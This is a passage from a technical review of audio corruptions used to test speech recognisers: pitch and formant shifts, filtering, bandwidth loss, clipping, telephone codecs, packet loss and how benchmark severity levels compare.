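Resampling multiplies all frequencies by the same factor, so it shifts the formants, which come from the vocal tract, along with F0, which comes from the vocal folds. The example in the table is the neutral vowel at the start of "about", spoken by a man with an F0 of 120 Hz. For this vowel, the vocal tract behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end, whose lowest resonance is the speed of sound divided by four times the tube's length. The last column gives the vocal tract length that would produce the shifted formants under this rule.

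| Shift | F0 (Hz) | Formants (Hz) | Vocal tract (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 500, 1,500, 2,500 | 17.5 |
| Up 3 semitones | 143 | 595, 1,784, 2,973 | 14.7 |
| Up 12 semitones | 240 | 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 | 8.8 |
| Down 3 semitones | 101 | 420, 1,261, 2,102 | 20.8 |
| Down 12 semitones | 60 | 250, 750, 1,250 | 35.0 |

When a pitch shift moves the formants too, raising a man's voice by 3 semitones leaves it with a man's pitch but a vocal tract about as long as an average woman's, which is unusual but possible. Raising it an octave gives it a woman's pitch and a vocal tract not much longer than a newborn's. A vowel can then have a first formant of 1,000 Hz and a second of 3,000 Hz, a combination found in no adult vowel. Lowering the original vowel an octave implies a 35-centimetre vocal tract, which nobody has, but its first two formants fall close to those of a man's vowel in "boot",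 so a recogniser could mistake one vowel for another.

The ratios between the formants stay the same, which probably helps listeners, who are used to hearing the same vowel from people of different sizes. Katkov and colleagues write that pitch changes don't greatly affect human comprehension. That is plausible for a few semitones, but an octave shift takes the voice outside the range of adult speech, so a tester should check comprehension with listeners.

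### On the mel scale

On a mel scale, a pitch shift moves the upper harmonics further than the lower ones, so Tran and colleagues' description of it as a vertical translation of the harmonics on the spectrogram is only approximate. With 80 filters covering 0 to 8,000 Hz, neighbouring filters are about 35 mels apart. Raising the vowel by 3 semitones moves its three formants up by 86, 137 and 155 mels, or roughly 2, 4 and 4 rows of the log-mel spectrogram. Raising it by an octave moves them by 11, 17 and 19 rows.

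The gaps between harmonics also widen, from 120 Hz to 240 Hz for a rise of an octave. Of the 80 filters, those near 2,500 Hz are each about 200 Hz wide at the base. In the original recording, each of these filters catches at least one harmonic. After the shift, some fall between harmonics and register little energy, so smooth peaks break up into stripes. Women's voices often produce the same stripes, so this change alone shouldn't cause problems for a recogniser trained on speech from both sexes.

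A pitch shift damages the top of the frequency range in the same way as a speed change by the same factor. For example, raising the pitch by 3 semitones pushes everything above about 6,700 Hz out of a recording sampled at 16 kHz.

### Keeping the formants in place

Other methods move F0 and leave the formants close to where they were. The best known is pitch-synchronous overlap-add (PSOLA):

1. Find the moment in each cycle of the voice when the vocal folds close.
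2. Cut out a piece about two cycles long around each of these moments, and fade it in and out.
3. Place the pieces closer together to raise the pitch, or farther apart to lower it, repeating or dropping some to keep the duration.
4. Add the pieces where they overlap.

Raising a voice from 120 Hz to 240 Hz reduces the spacing between pieces from 8.3 to 4.2 milliseconds, so the program uses each piece twice. Each piece contains the vocal tract's response to one closure of the vocal folds, so the formants stay near 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. The method needs accurate timing, which is hard to get from creaky or noisy voices. Lowering the 120 Hz voice by an octave increases the spacing to 16.7 milliseconds, about the length of a piece, so the pieces barely overlap and the voice may sound buzzy.

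Alternatively, a program can correct the spectral envelope, the smooth curve over the tops of the harmonics that shows the formants. If $X(f)$ is the strength of the original at frequency $f$ and $E(f)$ is its envelope, the corrected spectrum is

$$Y(f) = X(f/r)\,\frac{E(f)}{E(f/r)}$$

The division removes the formants that moved with the harmonics, and the multiplication puts the original ones back. WORLD, a widely used speech analysis and synthesis program, gets the same result by splitting speech into F0, envelope and a measure of breathiness, changing F0, and rebuilding the sound. Torres, Roebel and Obin (2025), in *PitchFlower*, object that this treats F0 as independent of the rest of the voice and often produces unnatural speech. But *Neural Pitch-Shifting and Time-Stretching with Controllable LPCNet* (2021) reports that methods which separate the voice from the vocal tract usually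 preserve the voice's character better than a phase vocoder does. It also shows that LPCNet, a neural speech synthesiser, misses the requested pitch unless modified, so testers who use neural tools should measure F0 afterwards.

All these methods preserve the shape of the pitch contour if they scale F0 by a constant factor. A rising tone in Mandarin still rises, so the transcript stays valid.

Formants can also be shifted without changing F0. In *No Pitch Left Behind*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023) resampled speech, which shifted F0, formants and duration together, then used PSOLA to restore the original F0 and duration. Testing the same recordings with an F0-only shift, a formant-only shift and an ordinary pitch shift could show which change causes the errors, which an ordinary shift alone can't do.

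### What a shifted voice represents

Katkov and colleagues intend their pitch shift to represent speakers with different F0s, singing, and the speech of people with certain medical conditions. An ordinary shift imitates the first two poorly because it scales the formants along with F0. Shifting a singer up an octave this way has the effect of halving their vocal tract length, which doesn't happen in real singing, so a formant-preserving shift would be closer.

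Speakers differ in both F0 and formants, but by unequal amounts. To make men's voices in training data resemble women's, and the reverse, Fucci and colleagues drew the new F0 from a distribution centred on 250 Hz for women and 140 Hz for men, a difference of 10 semitones. They raised the formants by a factor of only 1.2, or about 3 semitones, to make a voice female. An ordinary shift of 3 semitones therefore leaves a man's pitch too low for a typical woman, and one of 10 semitones moves the formants much too far.

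Their training results suggest that the distinction affects recognition accuracy. They trained a Conformer model on 504 hours of TED talks, about 70% of them by men. Adding voices altered this way, and others with only F0 changed, reduced the WER for women from 8.51% to 7.67% on the larger of two test sets. Stretching or squeezing the whole frequency axis by up to 10% instead, which is closer to an ordinary pitch shift, raised the WER slightly above the original figure, to 8.61%. The two methods also differed in how far they moved the frequencies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distinction.

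Children have a high F0 and a short vocal tract, so an adult's voice raised by several semitones can sound childlike. But children also time their words differently and articulate less consistently, and a pitch shift doesn't change the adult's timing or articulation, so a recogniser that transcribes pitch-shifted adult speech accurately may still fail on children's speech.

Voice disguise and media effects are much closer matches, since the people who produce them often use the same software. Examples include a witness whose voice a broadcaster has lowered, and squeaky cartoon characters. *PSVRF* (2022), which describes a method for restoring disguised voices, reports that shifting the pitch back recovers the original F0 but doubles the artefacts. Its method recovers the formants and high frequencies more clearly.

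### Severity ladders

The ladders differ so much that one test's hardest level can be milder than another's easiest:

| Test | Task | Shift in semitones |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Transcription | 3, 6, 9 and 12, up and down |
| Shao and colleagues | Sound classification | Random, 4–5 or 5–7, up or down |
| *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* | Detecting fake voices | 0.5, 1 and 2, up and down |
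| Tran and colleagues | Recognising emotions and voice disorders | Random, with a spread of 0.05 to 0.3 |

About two thirds of the shifts at the top level used by Tran and colleagues are smaller than 0.3 semitones, or about 2 Hz for a 120 Hz voice. People's pitch varies far more than this within a sentence. By contrast, even the mildest level in SRB makes a man sound as if he had a woman's vocal tract.

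*An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026), a study of automatic measures of audio quality, treats shifts of 1 or 2 semitones as harmless variation in style and shifts of 4 or 8 as severe distortion. *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation* (2026) also stays within 2 semitones when it alters recordings slightly to see whether a recogniser's transcript changes. By the first study's standard, the whole deepfake ladder is mild, and all of SRB's levels except the first are well into the severe range.

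The number of semitones also hides a difference between directions. The table gives the quality estimates for SRB's shifts on the rescaled DNSMOS measure, where higher means worse:

| Shift (semitones) | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 38 |
| 6 | 38 | 49 |
| 9 | 44 | 66 |
| 12 | 46 | 81 |

Lowering a voice by an octave therefore counts as far more damaging than raising it by an octave, although both are severity 4. PESQ again gives nearly every level the same poor score, about 86, probably because even a small shift puts the harmonics in the wrong place. The exception is the score of 55.5 for 9 semitones down, which Shah and colleagues don't explain and which may be an error. It leaves that level with a combined quality score of 53, against 61 for the much smaller shift of 3 semitones down, so the same number of extra errors would count for more in NWERD at the harder level.

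### Errors on shifted speech

The size of a pitch shift seems to matter less than one would expect. When Katkov and colleagues shifted English speech, the error rates of all seven recognisers rose noticeably, by about the same amount at every shift size. A Conformer transducer performed best. They found much the same pattern in Italian and German with three of the recognisers. They suggest that moving speech outside the range of the training data is enough to degrade recognition, however far it moves.

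This explanation is less convincing for small shifts, because a man's voice raised by a semitone is still an ordinary man's voice. The errors may instead come from artefacts of the phase vocoder, which processes the recording whatever the size of the shift. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) shows how to check for such artefacts. It scales F0 by factors from 0.5 to 2.0 with a neural synthesiser, SiFi-GAN, and includes a factor of 1.0, which sends the speech through the synthesiser without changing its pitch. Any loss of quality at 1.0 must come from the synthesiser. With the stretch-and-resample method, a factor of 1.0 changes almost nothing, so the closest equivalent would be a very small shift, such as a tenth of a semitone.

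Torres and colleagues found that the choice of pitch-shifting method affects the error rate. They shifted audiobook recordings by up to 6 semitones in each direction with several methods and transcribed the results with an English-only version of Whisper. SiFi-GAN led to the fewest errors and WORLD to the most, with their own neural system, PitchFlower, in between. Cleaning up WORLD's output with a neural network improved its estimated sound quality but not its word error rate, so better-sounding speech isn't necessarily easier to recognise. Studies that use pitch shift should report the method as well as the number of semitones.

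Sensitivity to pitch shift also depends on the recogniser. In SRB, Canary was much more sensitive than the medium and large Whisper models to changes in both pitch and speed. Shah and colleagues show the effect of each corruption in graphs, but their tables combine pitch with the other special effects. In that category, Canary's NWERD in Spanish was 30.5 and Whisper large-v2's was 9.2, so the category's gap isn't limited to English. In the study of audio quality measures, Whisper's encoder also reacted less than the others tested to shifts of 1 or 2 semitones, although that test measured changes in the encoder's output and not transcription errors.

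*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) measures how often speech recognisers hallucinate text. It reports that Whisper and Seamless, a recogniser and translator from Meta, are consistently vulnerable to structured changes such as pitch shifts, though pitch shifts did less harm than adversarial attacks. Whisper also did worse than the Conformer transducer in the comparison by Katkov and colleagues, so its lead over Canary doesn't make it the best choice for pitch-shifted speech.

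The results of another benchmark are hard to compare with these. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested 41 speech-to-text models on 16 corruptions, including pitch shift. Its tables add the scores for all 16 together. A chart separates the corruptions, but it covers only five of the models and gives scores relative to the best performer on each corruption. The scores measure how similar in meaning a model's transcripts of clean and corrupted speech are, rather than how many words are wrong, so a model that made the same mistake on both would not be penalised for it.

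Systems that answer spoken questions appear less sensitive to pitch. In *VoiceBench* (2024), a test of voice assistants, the speaker's pitch had little effect on answer quality, except for one model, VITA. Speaking speed mattered more. As in the noise tests with spoken questions, though, a model may mishear words and still answer correctly.

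## Spectral distortion: filtering, bandwidth loss, clipping and codecs

The term "spectral distortion" has no agreed definition. Speech-coding engineers use it for a specific measure, the average difference in decibels between two spectra, while others apply it to almost any change in sound quality. Benchmarks split the corruptions it covers across several categories. SRB groups filtering, resampling and gain under "audio processing", but bass and treble boosts under "special effects". WildASR classes clipping and telephone coding as environmental degradation, along with reverberation.

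Sorting spectral distortions by mechanism is useful because the mechanism determines how much a recogniser could undo. A filter makes some frequencies weaker or stronger, which a recogniser can often correct. Resampling to a lower rate permanently removes the upper frequencies. Clipping and coding add components that depend on the speech itself.

### Filters and equalisers

A filter multiplies the strength of each frequency by a fixed factor, so it shifts each row of the log-mel spectrogram by a roughly constant amount, as a microphone's response does. Subtracting each row's average corrects a mild spectral tilt.

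The subtraction fails when the filter pushes a band below the noise floor, meaning the faint noise that enters after the filter, for example when a program rounds samples to 16 bits. If the speech in a band has power $P$, the filter multiplies it by $G$ and the floor has power $N$, the band's value in decibels is

$$10 \log_{10}(GP + N)$$

Suppose a vowel reaches 40 dB in some band, a consonant reaches 20 dB, and the floor is at 0 dB. A filter that cuts the band by 10 dB gives 30.0 and 10.4 dB, which preserves nearly all of the 20 dB contrast. A 50 dB cut gives 0.4 and 0.0 dB. Subtracting the average leaves this 0.4 dB contrast unchanged, and amplifying the band would also amplify the floor.

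SRB uses SoX to boost the bass by 20, 30, 40 and 50 dB and the treble by 10, 23, 36 and 50 dB. Most of these boosts exceed the useful range of SoX's tone controls, which ends at about 20 dB. A 50 dB boost multiplies amplitudes by 316, and SoX cuts off any sample that exceeds full scale. The upper levels therefore probably clip the speech as well as tilting its spectrum, and if a recogniser fails on them, the clipping may be the cause.

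Low-pass filters weaken frequencies above a cut-off, some much more steeply than others. Shah and colleagues used a SoX filter that removes nearly everything above the cut-off. Li and colleagues used second-order Butterworth filters with cut-offs from 100 to 800 Hz. Above the cut-off, these weaken the sound by only about 12 dB more for each doubling of frequency. They chose these filters to imitate blocked microphone ports, ageing hardware and microphone arrays pointed the wrong way. The table shows how much each filter weakens the three formants of the neutral vowel in "about".

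| Filter | At 500 Hz | At 1,500 Hz | At 2,500 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterworth, 800 Hz cut-off | 0.6 dB | 11 dB | 20 dB |
| Butterworth, 100 Hz cut-off | 28 dB | 47 dB | 56 dB |
| SoX, 500 Hz cut-off | 6 dB | About 120 dB | About 120 dB |

A steep low-pass filter with a cut-off of 500 Hz erases the upper formants, while a gentle one with a cut-off of 100 Hz leaves them faint but possibly recoverable, even though the lower cut-off looks far harsher. Testers should therefore report the slope as well as the cut-off.

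### Bandwidth loss

Resampling removes the top of the spectrum too. SRB resamples 16 kHz audio to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 of its rate. The lowest rate is 2 kHz, which leaves only content below 1,000 Hz. The program then has to convert the audio back to 16 kHz, or the recogniser would process it at the wrong speed. *LambdaMark* (2026), a study of hidden watermarks in audio, describes this step in its own resampling test. Shah and colleagues don't mention it, but their quality scores imply that they did the same. Their speed changes, which put the speech out of alignment with the original, get PESQ scores of 83 to 86, whereas their resampled speech scores 7 to 53.

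SRB's low-pass cut-offs are 4,000, 2,833, 1,666 and 500 Hz. The parameter table gives the last three in kHz, which must be an error, since 16 kHz audio contains nothing above 8,000 Hz. Resampling and steep low-pass filtering do nearly the same thing, so one table can rank all eight settings. The quality score is the average of the rescaled PESQ and DNSMOS estimates, and a higher score means worse quality.

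| Highest frequency left | SRB setting | Log-mel rows still in use (of 80) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 Hz | Resampling, level 1 | 72 | 14 |
| 4,000 Hz | Resampling, level 2 | 60 | 27 |
| 4,000 Hz | Low-pass, level 1 | 60 | 33 |
| 2,833 Hz | Low-pass, level 2 | 51 | 37 |
| 2,000 Hz | Resampling, level 3 | 43 | 49 |
| 1,666 Hz | Low-pass, level 3 | 39 | 51 |
| 1,000 Hz | Resampling, level 4 | 28 | 63 |
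| 500 Hz | Low-pass, level 4 | 17 | 78 |

Removing frequencies above 4,000 Hz leaves the lowest three formants intact, and vowels stay clear. But an [s] loses most of its hiss and becomes hard to tell from an [f], as on old telephone lines.

A 1,666 Hz cutoff also removes the hiss of "sh" and much of the burst that distinguishes [t] from [p]. Vowels made with the tongue far forward lose their second formant, which is near 2,300 Hz when a man says "see". The first formant of "see", near 300 Hz, is almost the same as that of "sue", so the two words become much more alike.

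At 500 Hz, little remains except the pitch, the rhythm and the first formant of some vowels. A listener could probably tell a question from a statement but identify few words, so testers should check this level with human listeners, as they should for heavy noise.

High-pass filters remove low frequencies instead. SRB sets the cutoffs at 500, 1,333, 2,166 and 3,000 Hz, again printing kHz for Hz. The 500 Hz filter removes F0 and the first formant of the vowel in "see". The 3,000 Hz filter removes nearly everything that distinguishes one vowel from another and leaves mostly consonant hiss. Its quality score is 78, the same as that of the 500 Hz low-pass filter, which keeps the opposite end of the spectrum.

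### Clipping and gain

Clipping happens when a signal is too strong for the equipment or the file format, so its peaks come out flat. *A Fast Solver for Interpolating Stochastic Differential Equation Diffusion Models* (2026), which describes a method for restoring damaged speech, defines hard clipping at a threshold $\xi$ as

$$y[n] = \begin{cases} s[n] & \text{if } |s[n]| < \xi \\ \xi \cdot \text{sign}(s[n]) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

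Clipping flattens the waveform's peaks, which creates frequencies that were not in the original. A pure tone at 200 Hz gains harmonics at frequencies such as 600, 1,000 and 1,400 Hz, and any that would land above 8,000 Hz fold back to lower frequencies. In a vowel, most of the new components fall on the voice's existing harmonics and fill the valleys between formants. The spectrogram flattens as it does in noise, but only while the speech is loud, so pauses stay clean and weak consonants are unchanged. If the tester then restores the overall loudness, those consonants are stronger relative to the vowels than in the original.

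Applying a large gain is in effect a clipping test. Shah and colleagues multiplied the samples by 10, 20, 30 and 40 with torchaudio's volume function, which limits the results to the range from −1 to 1. At 10×, this clips any sample whose magnitude was above a tenth of full scale. Without the limit, the gain would only add 20 to 32 dB to every log-mel value. PESQ brings two recordings to the same level before comparing them, so a change in volume alone would barely affect it. The quality scores of 61, 76, 80 and 82 for the four gain levels therefore confirm that the gain did more than change the volume.

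The tests set the threshold in different ways, so their clipping levels are hard to compare. The share of clipped samples gives a common scale. Speech has many small samples and few large ones, and if the average absolute amplitude is $m$, the share above a threshold $t$ is roughly $e^{-t/m}$. The table applies this formula to a recording with an average absolute amplitude of 0.04 of full scale.

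| Test | Threshold | Samples clipped |
|---|---|---|
| *LambdaMark* | 0.5 of full scale | Almost none |
| Shah and colleagues | 0.1, 0.05, 0.033 and 0.025 of full scale | 8%, 29%, 43% and 54% |
| Tay and colleagues | Set separately for each recording | 40% |
| Li and colleagues | 1.2 to 0.2 times the average amplitude, in six steps | 30% to 82% |

The amount of clipping depends on the recording's loudness only in the first two rows. The same SRB level therefore clips a loud speaker more than a quiet one, whereas Tay and colleagues clip both equally. The speech-restoration study sets its threshold at random between 5% and 30% of the peak. It reports that 0.11 percent of samples are clipped, but thresholds that low should clip roughly a tenth of them, so the figure is probably a proportion (11%).

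### Telephone codecs, MP3 and bit depth

A codec converts speech into fewer bits for transmission and back again. Tay and colleagues tested two telephone codecs. G.711, the standard for landlines and much internet telephony, treats each sample separately:

1. The program resamples the speech to 8 kHz, which removes everything above 4,000 Hz.
2. It compresses each sample $x$, with $\mu = 255$:

$$F(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1 + \mu|x|)}{\ln(1 + \mu)}$$

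3. It rounds the result to one of 256 values, which takes 8 bits per sample, or 64,000 bits a second.
4. The receiver reverses the formula, and the tester resamples the speech to 16 kHz.

The compression in step 2 makes the rounding steps about 46 times finer near silence than evenly spaced steps, and nearly 6 times coarser near full scale. The rounding error therefore rises and falls with the speech and usually stays well below it. In plain bit-depth reduction, the error doesn't shrink as the speech gets quieter. *LambdaMark* includes a test that rounds audio to 8 bits. With evenly spaced steps, a weak [f] with a peak of 0.003 of full scale would round to silence, whereas G.711 has about 13 levels on each side of zero to represent it.

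GSM, the codec of early digital mobile phones, describes the speech with a model of the voice. Tay and colleagues say only that they used GSM, which most likely means the original full-rate version. It works as follows:

1. The program resamples the speech to 8 kHz and cuts it into 20-millisecond frames of 160 samples.
2. For each frame, it computes a filter that predicts every sample from the eight before it. This filter captures the formants, and the program subtracts its predictions from the speech.
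3. For each quarter of the frame, it finds the earlier stretch that best matches what is left and subtracts a scaled copy, which removes most of the voice's regular repetition.
4. It keeps only every third sample of the remainder and rounds each one to 3 bits.
5. The receiver rebuilds the remainder, adds the repetition back and applies the formant filter.

GSM encodes speech at 13,000 bits a second, about a fifth of G.711's rate. Both codecs lose the upper half of the spectrum, but GSM also reproduces the remaining half less accurately, and its model suits a single voice better than music or background noise. One would therefore expect GSM to cause more recognition errors than G.711.

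MP3 compression removes components that people can't hear because louder neighbouring components mask them. The speech-restoration study degrades speech with MP3 at 16 to 64 kilobits per second, which is low enough to introduce audible artefacts and narrow the bandwidth.

### Lost packets and missing pieces

Internet calls send speech in packets, and a packet that arrives too late leaves a gap. Li and colleagues simulated losses of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% with the Gilbert model, which switches at random between receiving and losing packets. If $p$ is the chance of switching from receiving to losing at each packet, and $q$ is the chance of switching back, then

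$$\text{loss rate} = \frac{p}{p+q}, \qquad \text{average gap} = \frac{1}{q} \text{ packets}$$

The same loss rate can do very different amounts of damage, depending on how long the gaps are. With 20-millisecond packets and a 20% loss rate, gaps average 25 milliseconds when $q$ is 0.8 and 100 milliseconds when $q$ is 0.2, which is long enough to remove a consonant. Li and colleagues report their loss rates but neither probability. They also score answers to spoken questions rather than transcripts, so their results can't be converted into word error rates.

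Zeroing a band of frequencies acts like a narrow filter. Developers know it mainly from SpecAugment, a training method that blanks random frequency bands and time segments of the spectrogram. Shah and colleagues note that Whisper's developers altered the training audio only with SpecAugment. A test with blanked bands may therefore resemble the training data of many recognisers.

Zeroing chunks of time was the harshest of the four corruptions that Ginjala and colleagues tested. When they silenced 30% of the audio, WER rose from 4.7% to 33.9% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, from 7.8% to 36.8% for Whisper large-v3 and from 11.5% to 57.8% for Whisper small. The lowest of these error rates may be close to the best possible, since a recogniser that transcribed every audible word and left out the rest could still miss a large share of the transcript. Whisper small also inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in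 loops that repeated the same phrase, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted 1,353, with 3% in loops. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has a large language model as its decoder, but that doesn't guarantee so few repetitions. The two Granite-Speech models also have one, but they compress the audio heavily before it reaches the decoder, and about half of their insertions were repetitions.

### Modulation effects

Chorus, phaser and tremolo vary the sound continuously. A chorus adds copies whose delay drifts, so one voice sounds like several. SRB adds two copies and raises the shorter delay from 30 to 90 milliseconds. A phaser moves a set of notches through the spectrum, and SRB raises its feedback from 0.3 to 0.9. Tremolo makes the loudness rise and fall. SRB does this 20 times a second, at depths of 50%, 66%, 83% and 100%, so at the last level the voice fades to nothing every 50 milliseconds. That level has a quality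 score of 99, close to the 101 for white noise at 0 dB. The strongest phaser scores 80 and the strongest chorus only 56.

### Audio-processing scores in SRB

SRB's audio-processing score averages results for resampling, gain, low-pass filters and high-pass filters over all four levels. An appendix gives further results by dataset, labelled NWERD, but they appear to be plain WERD. For example, the appendix lists 205 for Canary on accented Spanish, and the main text gives its WERD as 205% and its NWERD as 700%. The last column below uses the appendix's figures.

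| Recogniser | Parameters (millions) | English NWERD | WER rise on LibriSpeech (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1,100 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 1,550 | 12.7 | 6.9 |
| Canary 1B | 1,000 | 18.2 | 12.3 |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 27.8 | 19.1 |
| HuBERT XL | 964 | 29.1 | 18.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 | 39.5 | 24.7 |
| Whisper base | 74 | 88.8 | 63.6 |

Whisper base is surprisingly sensitive to audio processing. On clean LibriSpeech its WER is 5.9%, close to Whisper large-v2's 3.9%, and environmental noise adds only 6.6 points. Audio processing adds 63.6 points, nine times as much as for large-v2. The gap is similar in Spanish, where the NWERD scores are 133.2 for base and 19.4 for large-v2.

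Within the Whisper family, average WER rises less in larger models, by 63.6 points for base, 27.9 for small, 19.1 for medium and 6.9 for large-v2. The base version of wav2vec 2.0 is also small, with 95 million parameters, but its WER rises by only 30.6 points. Runaway text is a likely reason for the difference, because Whisper's decoder can repeat a phrase indefinitely and a CTC model such as wav2vec 2.0 can't. The average covers only 16 combinations of corruption and level, so if Whisper base reached a WER of 500% on just two of them, those two would account for almost the whole rise. A median over recordings, or a separate count of insertions, would show whether this happened.

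### Clipping and telephone speech by language

Tay and colleagues measured clipping and the two telephone codecs separately. The table gives the average increase in error rate for their seven recognisers, in WER points for English and CER points for the other languages.

| Language | Clipping, read | Clipping, conversation | G.711, read | G.711, conversation | GSM, read | GSM, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
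| English | 11.5 | 10.7 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Chinese | 10.1 | 22.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| Japanese | 8.5 | 32.3 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Korean | 12.5 | 27.0 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 28.0 |

Clipping almost always does much more harm than telephone coding, partly because flattening 40% of the samples is a severe distortion, while telephone coding is no worse than an ordinary phone call. Short replies are especially vulnerable. One recogniser transcribed a clipped "ah yeah" as "I'm with breast".

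As with far-field speech, Nova 2 inflates the averages. Clipping raised its WER on read English from 6.0% to 60.4%, while the other six recognisers' WERs rose by 2.0 to 6.8 points, with Scribe V1 the least affected. Qwen2-Audio had the smallest rise in Chinese, at 2.5 points, but its rise in Korean was 23.1 points.

The codec results contain an oddity. GSM causes more errors than G.711 in six of the eight comparisons, as one would expect from its lower bit rate. On read English, however, G.711 appears to do nearly six times as much harm as GSM, and on read Korean it is also slightly worse. The results for individual recognisers trace both reversals to Qwen2-Audio:

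| Read speech | Qwen2-Audio, G.711 | Qwen2-Audio, GSM | Average of the other six, G.711 | Average of the other six, GSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (WER points) | +42.5 | +3.0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Korean (CER points) | +18.2 | +10.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

For the other six, GSM is the more harmful codec in both languages, and neither codec has much effect on read speech. Qwen2-Audio doesn't fail on all G.711 audio, because its error rate on Chinese fell by 0.3 points with that codec. It also doesn't seem to fail on English telephone speech in general, because an increase in errors of the same size on English conversation would have raised the seven-model average by about 6 points, and that average rose by only 0.6.

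Tay and colleagues don't explain the collapse. Their examples of errors on telephone speech include a sentence about Tibetan meditation that an unnamed recogniser transcribed as a string of "[sigh]" labels. If Qwen2-Audio produced long strings like that for even a modest share of the recordings, they could account for most of the 42.5 points. Reading its transcripts would show whether they do.

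## How severity levels are set, and whether they can be compared

A tester can set severity levels by steps in a physical parameter such as SNR or RT60, by an audio quality estimate from a program such as PESQ or DNSMOS, by how many words listeners understand, or by how many errors a reference recogniser makes. Physical steps take no extra work, since the tester has to set the parameter anyway. PESQ needs the clean original as well as the corrupted audio. Listening tests need people and time. Using a reference recogniser requires only transcripts, but it is circular because it judges recognisers by another recogniser's errors.

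Most benchmarks set severity levels in physical steps, which differ from one benchmark to the next. The table compares several of them with the levels in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Blindly Estimated Room Embeddings Using a Dispersion-Calibrated Score* (Xiang, Götz and colleagues, 2026), a study of room acoustics. For scales with an even number of levels, the "middle" column lists both middle levels.

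| Corruption | Test | Mildest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (SNR) | Shah and colleagues | 30 dB | 20 and 10 dB | 0 dB |
| | Ginjala and colleagues | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
| | Tran and colleagues | 40 dB | 20 and 16.5 dB | 12 dB |
| | Xiang and colleagues | 15 to 25 dB | 5 to 15 dB | −5 to 5 dB |
| | Shao and colleagues, most noise types | 5 to 6 dB | – | 5 to 7 dB |
| Reverberation (RT60) | Shah and colleagues, simulated rooms | 0.27 s | 0.58 and 0.99 s | 1.33 s |
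| | Ginjala and colleagues | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 1.0 s |
| | Tay and colleagues | 0.4 s | 0.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Speed or tempo | Shah and colleagues, faster | 1.25× | 1.5× and 1.75× | 2× |
| | Shao and colleagues, tempo | 4 to 6% | – | 8 to 12% |
| | Tran and colleagues, spread of tempo | 1.05 | 1.15 and 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Pitch (semitones) | Shah and colleagues | 3 | 6 and 9 | 12 |
| | Shao and colleagues | 4 to 5 | – | 5 to 7 |
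| | Tran and colleagues, spread of shift | 0.05 | 0.15 and 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Spectral distortion | Shah and colleagues, low-pass cut-off | 4,000 Hz | 2,833 and 1,666 Hz | 500 Hz |
| | Xiang and colleagues, share of mel bands blanked | 5 to 15% | 15 to 25% | 25 to 35% |

A result reported only by level number can't be compared with results from other benchmarks, because the same level can mean different severities. Level 3 noise has an SNR of 20 dB in one of these tests, 10 dB in another and 0 dB in a third, so the noise power differs by up to a factor of 100. A level 3 pitch shift is 9 semitones for Shah and colleagues and usually less than 0.15 semitones for Tran and colleagues. For level 3 reverberation, two of the tests nearly agree, with RT60s of 0.99 and 1.0 seconds, but the third uses 1.6 seconds.

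### Steps in a physical parameter

Whether steps are equal depends on the unit. Tran and colleagues increased the amplitude of their white noise in nearly equal steps, from 0.01 to 0.25 times the standard deviation of the speech signal. The six signal-to-noise ratios are 40, 26, 20, 16.5, 14 and 12 dB, so the first step is 14 dB and the last only 2 dB. Equal steps of 10 dB don't add equal numbers of errors either, as the Aurora-2 results showed.

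The parameter can also be a poor predictor of how much a corruption affects a single recording. Xiang and colleagues trained a network to describe a room from speech recorded in it, then measured how far each corruption shifted that description. The rank correlation between the size of the shift and the corruption's strength was only 0.28 for noise, 0.16 for blanked frequency bands and 0.17 for blanked stretches of time. Recognition errors might correlate more strongly with the parameter, since this network was trained to describe rooms rather than recognize speech. Xiang and colleagues did not compute a correlation across all three corruptions, because an SNR and a share of blanked bands have no common scale.

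A fine enough sweep of SNR makes level numbers unnecessary, because readers can look up the result at any SNR in the range. In their study of speech enhancement, Amar and colleagues tested every whole decibel from −10 to 30, with 14,832 noisy recordings at each of the 41 levels. Running a recogniser on about 600,000 recordings takes a lot of computation, but a tester could start with steps of 10 dB and add levels only where the error rate climbs.

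### Fixed levels and sampled ranges

Shao and colleagues drew the SNR of each recording at random from a range, because real noise varies and a fixed level lets a model adjust to one strength. For most of their noise types, level 1 covers 5 to 6 dB and level 2 covers 5 to 7 dB, both in half-decibel steps. The average SNR is therefore 5.5 dB at level 1 and 6 dB at level 2, so the noise is slightly weaker at level 2, which is meant to be harder. Level 2 also mixes in more kinds of noise, which may make up for this. Accuracy fell a little from level 1 to level 2, but the published averages include pitch and tempo changes, which are larger at level 2.

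They also compared a fixed level with a sampled range, using classifiers that adapt to the corrupted audio before being scored. Adaptation improved accuracy more at the fixed level, and they concluded that fixed levels give overly optimistic results. But in all nine comparisons, the classifiers were already more accurate on the sampled audio before adapting, so they had less room to improve. HuBERT's accuracy at classifying sounds such as coughs and laughter rose from 70.7% to 91.7% at the fixed level and from 78.8% to 91.4% on the sampled range. The fixed condition used station noise at 5 dB, the strongest level in the sampled range, while the sampled condition used six kinds of noise. The two conditions therefore differed in the average level, its spread and the type of noise.

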